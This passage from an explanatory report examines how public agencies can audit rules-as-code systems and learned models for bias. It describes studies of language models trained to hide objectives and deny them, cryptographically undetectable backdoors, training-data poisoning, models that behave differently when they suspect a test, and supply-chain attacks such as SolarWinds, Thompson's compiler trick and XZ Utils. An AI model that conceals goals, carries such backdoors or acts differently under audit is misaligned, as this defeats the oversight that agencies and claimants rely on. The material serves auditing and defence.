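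*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a related language, M++, for French tax law. It is also meant to follow the law "section by section, clause by clause", and its design makes correctness proofs easier. These languages make a wrong interpretation easier to find but can't prevent one. A programmer who misreads a section can still write the calendar-month rule in Catala directly below it, and the program will run without errors.

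### Comparing separate encodings

To find choices that one pair overlooked, an agency can ask a second pair to encode the law without seeing the first version. The agency then runs both programs on the same claims, including old claims and invented ones close to each limit. Comparing the programs' decisions avoids gauntlet173's objection to comparing code.

The comparison may produce thousands of disagreements that have only a few causes. If 3,000 of them involve people paid every four weeks, the person with authority over the rule needs to answer only one question about them.

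If two pairs interpret a phrase the same way, comparing their code will not reveal that they made a choice. In the earlier example, 60% of programmers would use the calendar month. The chance that two independent pairs choose differently is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so the comparison would miss Marta's problem about half the time. With three pairs, the chance that at least one differs is 72%. A written list of open questions is therefore worth having even if the agency pays for several encodings.

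Test cases have to come from a source other than the code. Witt and colleagues recommend writing tests for each provision from the Act's definitions and from court judgments, and starting as early as possible. An agency should also ask people who advise claimants for test cases, since they are more likely than a programmer to know someone with thirteen paydays a year.

### Publishing the rules and approving changes

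The agency can then publish the code, the test cases and the record of choices. Shay's team also recommended keeping enforcement code open to examination. Publishing the income rule for a benefit carries little risk, because claimants are entitled to know it. Publishing the exact thresholds of a fraud check is riskier, because it could help people avoid the check. The agency can still publish which equality it chose and the error rates for each group, and show the thresholds to an independent auditor.

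Nobody can expect parliament to vote on every rounding rule. If a minister has to approve 400 choices at once, the signature will mean very little. It is better to rank the choices by how many people and how much money they affect. In the example, the period for counting income would come first because it is worth 8 million euros a year. Parliament could settle the few largest choices in the law itself, and the minister others by regulation. Ideally, drafters would encode a bill before the vote, when an amendment is enough to fix a missing definition.

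Later changes need the same treatment. Caputo proposes legally requiring an agency to go through a new public process when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies. The same test makes sense for ordinary software. A change that starts rounding income to whole euros needs a minister's approval, even if it is a single line in a technical update, but one that makes the page load faster does not. If a shadow run shows that an update changes any decision, someone with authority over the rule should approve the reason.

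### Asking a language model to write the code

A language model can turn a section of law into code in seconds, but it has to make the same kinds of choices a human programmer does. If the request doesn't mention pay cycles, the model may use the calendar month without noting the alternative. The code will run, and tests written by the same model will probably pass because they rely on the same interpretation. Reviewers may also trust a neat, well-commented program more than they should.

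Agreement between several models is weak evidence that they interpreted the law correctly, because models often share mistakes, as they did in the test on Colombian law. A statute's translation into code may be harder to check than the answers on that test, because some of the questions it raises have no official answer yet.

Models may be more useful for finding choices than for making them. An agency could ask several models for ten encodings of the same section, run them all on past claims, and give lawyers the cases where the results differ. It could also ask each model to list all its assumptions and the words in the law that support each one. The models will miss some ambiguities and flag others that no lawyer would take seriously, so a person still has to read the law and decide what goes into the record of choices.

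## Checking a learned model for its makers' preferences

When an agency turns a law into code, it can record each interpretation and who approved it, but it can't do this for a learned model because nobody wrote the model's decisions down. A model that drafts letters, summarises files or recommends decisions may favour some people or some political views, and the agency has to find this out mostly by testing.

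### Why nobody can read the rules

In ordinary benefits software, an auditor can find the income limit by searching the code for "1000". A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's answers resemble the examples and get good ratings. No single weight contains the income limit, and what the model writes about Marta depends on a huge number of weights and on every word in her file.

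Researchers have tools that link patterns inside a model to recognisable subjects. These tools can give an auditor clues, but they don't produce a list of rules that a lawyer could compare with a statute. The model's makers know what they tried to teach it, but they too need tests to find out what it learned.

### Where preferences enter

| Stage | What the makers choose | Possible effect in a benefit office |
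|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts to include, leave out or repeat | The model handles common family situations well and unusual ones badly |
| Human ratings | Who compares the answers, and with what instructions | Raters who like confident answers teach the model to hide doubts about a claim |
| Written principles | Which traits or rules the training rewards | A rule against controversy makes the model vague about the right to appeal |
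| System prompt | Instructions the model receives before every conversation | A line about preventing fraud makes it more suspicious of everyone |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of written principles that the company rewards its model Claude for following. One is to discuss politics so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is not to push people to challenge their own perspectives. This choice has political effects because it favours leaving people's opinions as they are.

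The system prompt is the easiest place to add a preference because changing it requires no training, as xAI showed when it changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Anthropic uses its system prompt to ask for political balance and says this can make a substantial difference. But the prompt applies to the company's own chat service. Customers who connect their software directly to the model don't have to follow the same standards and can configure it to reflect their own values. A ministry that buys Claude this way, or through a reseller, may get a model that behaves differently from the one in the published tests.

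### What published principles let an outsider check

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution, which sets out the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. Outsiders can use these documents to hold the companies to their commitments. If a company promises balanced answers in its document but its model refuses to explain one party's tax policy, a user can point to the promise. Readers can also object to a principle, or compare two editions to see what the company changed.

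Readers of a company's published principles can't tell from the document how the company used it in training, how raters interpreted it, or what happened when two principles conflicted. The document may also not apply to a special version of the model that the company sells to governments, so an agency should ask whether it does. A developer who secretly added a preference is also unlikely to include it in the document.

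These documents state aims, as an instruction to approve safe buildings does. A tester can't verify such aims line by line, but an auditor can still collect answers that violate them.

### Testing for political lean

The usual test compares the model's answers to pairs of requests that differ only in the side taken. An office that wants to test its public chatbot could proceed like this:

1. Choose the topics and write a pair of requests for each, such as "Make the case for raising the income limit" and "Make the case for lowering the income limit".
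2. Send each request several times in new conversations, because answers vary. Use the same model version and instructions as the public service.
3. Have graders score each answer for depth, quality of evidence and caveats, and note any refusals.
4. Within each pair, record which side got the better answer.
5. Have people with different political views grade a sample, to check the main graders.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions.

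Anthropic tested six models in this way in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses. The main score, for even-handedness, was 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The company considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. It also measured how often each model mentioned opposing views, and the four rates it reported ranged from 31% to 46%.

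The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. If 94% means that about 81 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, an agency should ask how those 81 split. If the model had no lean, it would favour each side in about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A split of 45 to 36 could easily be chance, but 60 to 21 would be more than four standard deviations from even, which is strong evidence of a lean.

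OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

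Scores run from 0, for no bias, to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions caused little bias, and emotional ones caused a moderate amount.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. The rate is low partly because most people don't ask about politics, so it is a poor guide to bias in an office chatbot that gets questions about benefits policy all day.

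In 2025 three independent political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, and asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured how slanted answers seemed, which matters for public trust, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

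These results all cover models from 2025 or earlier and mainly concern US politics. An agency that buys a newer model or works outside the US needs a new test.

### Who decides what counts as balanced

The test's author chooses the topics, the wording and the definition of a fair answer, so the score partly reflects the author's preferences. For example, OpenAI's mildly liberal question on immigration is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, while its mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. The first is about people's motives and the second about a policy's effects, so a fair model could answer them differently. OpenAI found that emotional liberal questions made its models' answers less balanced than emotional conservative ones did. The models could be biased, but the liberal questions could also be more provocative.

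The results also depend on how the grader defines even-handedness. When Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat some of the grading, it agreed with the original grader on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But the two models may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The largest difference in Anthropic's ranking therefore depends partly on which model did the grading.

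The companies also have reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so critics can substitute their own and rerun the test. OpenAI says it has held feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum. An agency could go further by having two opposing groups each write half the questions and publishing the results for each half. If a model does badly on both halves, the disagreement over definitions matters much less.

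Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when the evidence strongly favours one side, because equally persuasive essays for both sides will mislead the reader. And a model can write balanced essays about welfare but still summarise some claimants' files unfairly. An office that uses a model on claims should focus most of its testing on paired files, such as two copies of the same claim, one with a supporting letter from a trade union and the other with one from a church. It still has to decide which error rates to equalise between groups, because Chouldechova's identity applies to learned models too.

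### The US neutrality rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, says models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

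*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo on how federal agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees those agencies. The memo requires suppliers to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, material for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, or details of any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

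The memo also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies don't have to apply it to models under a free, open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. When suppliers evaluate themselves, an agency might receive a bias score that the supplier calculated with its own questions, definition of fairness and grading model.

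The order and the memo were still in force in late 2026, but agencies were applying them differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had put the principles in its draft contract terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the principles were among the things Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to. The final clause took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually.

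The Department of Defense has kept both principles. Its guidance requires compliance and gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a complaint about a model's answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

The softer GSA clause still lets the government test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. A buyer is entitled to set requirements for a product, but an administration that both defines ideology and runs the test could also use the clause to push models towards its own views. Publishing the questions and the pass mark would let others check for this. Formal rulemaking, with public comments, is still to come.

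### Unintended and planted leans

A lean can be unintended, for example because the training data contain far more text from one side, or someone may have planted it. Suppose the office's model recommends investigating 3% of cleaners' claims but only 1% of otherwise similar claims from office workers. It may have learned this from old cases in which inspectors distrusted cash wages, or a developer may have trained it to treat cleaners more harshly. The recommendations would look the same either way, so testing them can show that the lean exists but not whether anyone intended it.

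To check whether a model reflects its makers' preferences, an auditor needs records of the training data, the instructions to raters and the changes to the model. Comparing earlier versions can help narrow the search. If the gap in outcomes between cleaners and office workers was 0.2 percentage points in one version and 2 points in the next, the auditor can concentrate on what the developers did in between. A sudden jump doesn't prove intent, since adding a new batch of past cases to the training data could also cause it.

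The office must stop the unfair recommendations whether the bias was a mistake or was planted. If the supplier made a mistake and reports it, the office can probably work with them. If someone planted the bias, there may be others, and the office can no longer rely on the supplier's own tests.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A planted preference is harder to find if the model has also learned to conceal it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could still find one. Their model had learned which kinds of answers an automatic rating system would score highly. They trained it to give such answers even when they were worse for users, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then searched the model for anything worrying, without knowing its objective.

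Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result also doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

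Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

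| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to complete as plain text | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools for prompting them. The apparent conflict with the 2025 exercise may be because the agent in *AuditBench* was a small model and had no tool for searching the training data. The best prompting tools bypass the normal chat format, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do.

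Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of one group of models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. For models that had learned it from examples and then had stronger training in concealment, the advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared. A dishonest developer would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect.

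The agent also found different behaviours with different tools. Using ordinary chat, it found a behaviour connected with animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it was given transcripts from a separate auditing program, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 and the deference in 41. An auditor should therefore use several methods, since repeating one can keep missing the same thing. Every model in the test had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a clean model.

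### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant one that no efficient test will detect. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

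Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor. Whoever holds a secret key can take any application and change it very slightly so that h̃ gives the answer they want. In a benefit office, the key holder could sell advice on which figure to change by a few cents. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T that reports either "suspicious" or "clean":

|P(T calls h suspicious) − P(T calls h̃ suspicious)| is negligible

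"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power as the key gets longer, so in practice the test does no better than guessing. There are two main results:

| | Auditor can only ask for decisions | Auditor also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of model |
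| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems, such as finding a hidden cluster in a random network, are hard |
| Guarantee | No efficient test can find even one input on which h and h̃ differ | No efficient test can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model |

Nobody has proved the assumptions, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. Anyone who rejects the first assumption would also have to doubt every digital signature on the internet.

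The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that any supplier has planted one. The result for auditors with full access covers models much simpler than today's language models, and whether it extends to them is an open question. The guarantee in the left-hand column also doesn't cover a political lean or a bias against cleaners, because it requires the two models to agree on every input an auditor could find, and those preferences affect ordinary cases. A planted preference is easier to detect by comparing decisions when it affects more people.

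The main danger from an undetectable backdoor is corruption in selected cases. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this danger without detecting the backdoor. The supplier could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose, although this is harder when the agency also depends on the supplier's expertise. The agency could add small random changes to each application before the model reads it, but this works only if the changes are large enough to disrupt the trigger and small enough to leave legitimate decisions unchanged. Training the delivered model a little further may not help, because some backdoors survive it.

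### Poisoned training data

An honest supplier can still deliver a model with a backdoor. Developers train language models on text from the public internet, so an outsider can try to poison the data by planting documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred documents were enough for every size of model they tested, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

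The planted behaviour in that experiment was only to produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. More dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a few bad documents are harmless just because the training set is huge.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which tell it when to show the hidden behaviour. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard for any efficient learner to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument.

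This doesn't refute Goldwasser and colleagues, because the trainer in their paper can tamper with the model in more ways. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the argument covers working out the trigger but not discovering the backdoor. An office may get such examples after an incident, but an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has none.

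### What an auditor should demand

| Demand | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Tests the supplier can't watch or influence, and a check that the model in use is the one the auditor tested | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Training records, including data sources, instructions to raters and written principles | Searching for poisoned data, and distinguishing a mistake from intent | Anything the supplier left out or falsified |
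| Earlier versions | Finding out when a lean appeared | Preferences that were there from the start |
| All system prompts and filters, including the reseller's | Testing the model as the public will meet it | Preferences in the weights |

Many suppliers will refuse to hand over weights because they are trade secrets. The agency could then propose having an independent auditor examine them on the supplier's premises. It could also choose an open model, but models described as open differ widely in what they include. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that under the GSA's definitions an "open-weight" model comes without its training code and data, while a "fully open" one includes them. Only a fully open model would let an auditor search the training data for poisoned examples.

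The easiest demand is probably for a fixed version of the model, because an audit is much less useful once the supplier has replaced the audited version. FedScoop reports that the GSA clause requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. Requiring notice before every change would be safer, because the supplier would not decide which changes count and the office could rerun its paired tests before switching.

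### What a clean result supports

A model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that someone was probably testing it. A pair of requests for persuasive essays on opposite sides of the abortion debate is fairly easy to recognise as a test. An office can make its tests less obvious by changing one detail in copies of real past files and mixing them with the day's normal work, while ensuring that the copies never cause a real letter to be sent. It should also compare the model's live decisions across groups. If a gap appears there but not in the tests, either the tests missed some kinds of case or the model treats tests differently from real cases.

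Testing can miss a planted preference by chance, even if the model never detects that it is being tested. If the preference affects 1 in 10,000 claims, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none of the affected claims.

How reassuring a clean audit is also depends on how often such audits succeed. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never accuses a clean model. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to:

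(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

If the audit succeeds 35.5% of the time, the chance falls only to 6.7%. If the audit cannot detect a backdoor, the chance stays at 10%. The 10% starting figure is invented. These results are probably optimistic, because a real supplier may hide things better than they were hidden in the *AuditBench* models.

An honest audit report would therefore make a narrow claim, such as "in 3,000 pairs of files resembling last year's claims, this version of the model, with these instructions, treated cleaners and office workers alike to within one percentage point". An office can use that claim to decide whether the model may sort incoming mail or draft letters that officials check. The claim is a poor basis for letting the model refuse claims on its own, because the model could pass every test even while a single key holder was selling approvals.

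## Limiting what developers and administrators can change

An audit, a minister's signature on a rule and a proof that the program follows the rule all lose their value if a developer or administrator can change the system afterwards. An agency therefore needs to know who can change a rule at each point between the published text and the computer that decides Marta's claim.

### From the published rule to the running program

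Suppose the minister has decided that the benefit office should average income over a year, and the office has published its source code, the text that programmers write and read. Before the office's servers can run the program, a compiler must translate this text into machine code, which people can barely read. The compiler runs on a computer called the build machine, and staff then install the machine code on the servers.

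| Step | Who could change the rule there | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved interpretation | Whoever edits the record of choices | Comparing the record with the signed regulation |
| Source code | A programmer with write access, or a thief with their password | Reading the code and its history |
| Libraries, meaning code from outside the office | The people who maintain them | Reading that code too, which few agencies do |
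| Compiler and build machine | The compiler's makers, the machine's administrators | Building the program again somewhere else |
| Finished program | Whoever holds the key that signs new versions | Comparing the file with an independent build |
| Settings, such as the income limit | Database administrators | Recalculating a sample of decisions |
| Running servers | Operations staff, the cloud company | Checking what the servers have loaded |

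Publishing the source code helps with only the first few rows. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a US company whose software monitors networks. The attackers' program swapped one source file for another during the build, then put the original back, so someone reading the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed and distributed the altered software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including US federal agencies.

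Settings are even easier to change. Many offices keep the income limit in a database table so that staff can raise it every January without calling a programmer. If an administrator lowers it from 1,000 to 900 euros for one night, the system will refuse Marta, whose average income is 975 euros, without any change to the code.

Engineers compare two programs using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a whole file. If someone changes the file, the hash almost certainly changes. An auditor can publish the hash of the version they examined, and the office can check it against the file on its servers. But a corrupted server can report the right hash while running something else. Some processors contain a protected component that measures what the machine loads and signs the measurement, a technique called remote attestation. The signed measurement is much harder to fake, but the office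 has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the measurement may not cover settings that the program reads later.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code. He described the trick in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science:

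1. The attacker adds an instruction to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the login program, it must also insert a second password that only the attacker knows. The login program's own source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds another instruction. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it must insert both instructions into the result.
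3. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it and restores the clean source code.

The trick works because developers usually build each version of a compiler with the previous one. Once installed, the compiler puts both instructions into every successor, even though neither appears in the source code of the compiler or the login program. In the benefit office, a compiler like this could recognise the line that compares income with the limit and add a condition about postcodes.

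Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust a program by reading its source code unless they also trust everything that translates and runs it. He warned that the same kind of trick could be hidden at a lower level, such as in the hardware's instructions. He had built a working version of the trick, and the programmer Russ Cox published its code in 2023.

An attack like Thompson's on one country's benefit program would take unusual effort and inside knowledge, because the compiler has to recognise the program even after programmers have rewritten it. Stealing an administrator's password is much easier. But attacks through compilers do happen. In the 2015 XcodeGhost incident, many Chinese developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools from unofficial sites because the official download was slow. The tools added malicious code to the developers' apps. They didn't reproduce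 themselves as Thompson's compiler did, but here too the developers' own source code contained no malicious code.

### Compiling twice and comparing builds

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a reply to Thompson in 2005 and developed it in his doctoral thesis of 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different source to check the first. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code and T the second compiler. The tester first confirms that A, given S, produces an exact copy of A. Then:

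1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, B. Its machine code will look different from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as S describes.
2. Compile S with B, which gives C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are two translations of the same source code. They should behave alike, so their translations of S should be identical. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, C will lack the trick and the comparison will fail.

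The method works even if T is slow or contains a different backdoor, as long as nothing in T affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which is much harder if different people wrote them. The tester still has to trust the computer that runs the comparison. A match only shows that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S.

A reproducible build lets anyone recreate a program, bit for bit, from its published source code and compare the result with the version that is running. Most builds are not reproducible because of incidental details. For example, the compiler may record the time of day or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and the Tor Project, which makes a privacy browser, have spent years removing such differences.

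The office, a university and an opposition party could each build a reproducible benefit program and compare hashes. If an attacker had corrupted only the office's build machine, as at SolarWinds, the office's hash would differ from the other two. The comparison wouldn't reveal a bad compiler that all three used, because they would get identical bad programs. Somebody also has to do the rebuilding and be able to stop a release when the hashes differ, and a single official can defeat the check by dismissing a mismatch as a technical glitch.

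### The maintainer of XZ Utils

Comparing builds gives no protection against an attacker who is trusted to supply the source code. XZ Utils is a small set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In 2021, a person using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, several accounts with almost no other history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else help. Collin was unpaid and overstretched, and he gradually gave Jia Tan the right to change the code and publish new versions.

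In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor. Most of it was in compressed files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it during the build was in the release package but not in the public code repository. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run any command through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

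Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the bad versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The supporting accounts suggest a group, but that is a guess.

Reproducible builds could have been falsely reassuring, because ten organisations starting from the same release package would all have built the same backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have exposed the extra script, but release packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference did not look suspicious. A benefit office could reduce this risk by building its libraries from the repository and asking for an explanation of every extra file in the release package.

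Background checks would not have helped much either, since Jia Tan did good work for more than two years. A second maintainer with enough time to question the first one's decisions would be better protection. Agencies that depend on a library could pay for this second maintainer, at very little cost compared with that of the systems that use the library. The discovery of the backdoor also depended a lot on luck, so it is weak evidence that people would find the next one in time.

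### Albania's AI minister

Jia Tan had to earn the right to make changes, but the head of a state IT agency has a great deal of power over its systems from their first day on the job. The Albanian case is therefore relevant to anyone who hopes that software will replace corruptible officials.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister of state for artificial intelligence, to oversee public procurement, according to the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reports that Rama promised bidding for public contracts would be "100% free of corruption". Parliament approved his new government a week later.

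El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that he was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or contributed to fraud. The government gave no details of human oversight or safeguards against manipulation, according to The Express Tribune (2025). A year later it still had not named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to the news agency EFE in ABC Color. The avatar's recorded speech to parliament stressed that Diella has no personal ambitions or interests, but the people who can change the program do.

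Diella's developers and administrators work at AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and also runs it. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, took action against eight people. A court ordered house arrest for AKSHI's director and deputy director, and prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

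The prosecutors allege several kinds of wrongdoing:

- The two officials helped to favour certain companies through tender criteria that broke the law, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.
- Senior officials took kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) takes this from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.
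- Other members of the group threatened competitors so that they would withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors suspect that kidnappers threatened one technology entrepreneur with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

None of this has been tried in court. IntelliNews reports that by August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and obtained orders to seize more than 40 million euros in property and cash from people in the case, but had not indicted anyone. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that in October the former director had to report regularly to the prosecutors, who were still investigating. She was still reporting to them in November.

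The Diella case shows that a government can give a system the job of preventing corruption while leaving control of that system with an agency whose own tenders later come under investigation. It is not evidence that Diella is corrupt, because Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

Diella had also done very little in procurement by September 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether it reduces corruption. That month, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. ABC Color reports that Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. The economy minister was aiming to bring AI into procurement by autumn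 of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

Diella has so far mostly served citizens directly. In a November 2026 video message, the government said Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 officially stamped documents since January 2025, and it presented procurement as a new task (24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Under the new procurement plan, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and companies will no longer have to collect paperwork because Diella will manage a virtual file for each one, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI system for procurement, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After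 “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

Even a program that scored every bid correctly would not prevent much of what the prosecutors allege. If an official requires bidders to have completed three contracts of a kind that only one company has ever held, the program will pick that company. It also can't protect a competitor from threats. The virtual files could add another weakness, because an administrator may be able to disqualify a competitor by removing one certificate from its file. Losing bidders who check by hand therefore need to see who wrote the criteria and who changed the files, as well as the scores.

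### Redirecting a programme with one instruction

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI would make it far easier for a leader to redirect a government. In a human administration, thousands of civil servants use discretion, and career officials usually outlast presidents. A leader who wants them to act differently has to persuade or replace them, which is slow. If AI systems did their work, the leader could change what the systems do almost instantly. One change to a prompt could make a welfare programme systematically favour one group over another.

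Schneier and Sanders accept that the same power could help an elected government do what its voters want. They also point out that the companies that make the models could alter them in ways the public can't see, and that political leaders could pressure those companies.

Ministers already redirect whole programmes by sending out a circular, and ordinary code can do it too, as Robodebt did in Australia. A prompt differs from a circular, though not necessarily from code, because it may have only two or three readers. A circular has thousands, and some of them will object, ask a lawyer or call a journalist. Whether this argument holds for a particular agency depends on how many people must approve a new instruction and how many can see it. Schneier and Sanders describe what could happen and don't report a government that has used a prompt this way.

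The nearest public example comes from a company. In 2025, xAI gave three accounts of unwanted changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok:

- In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.
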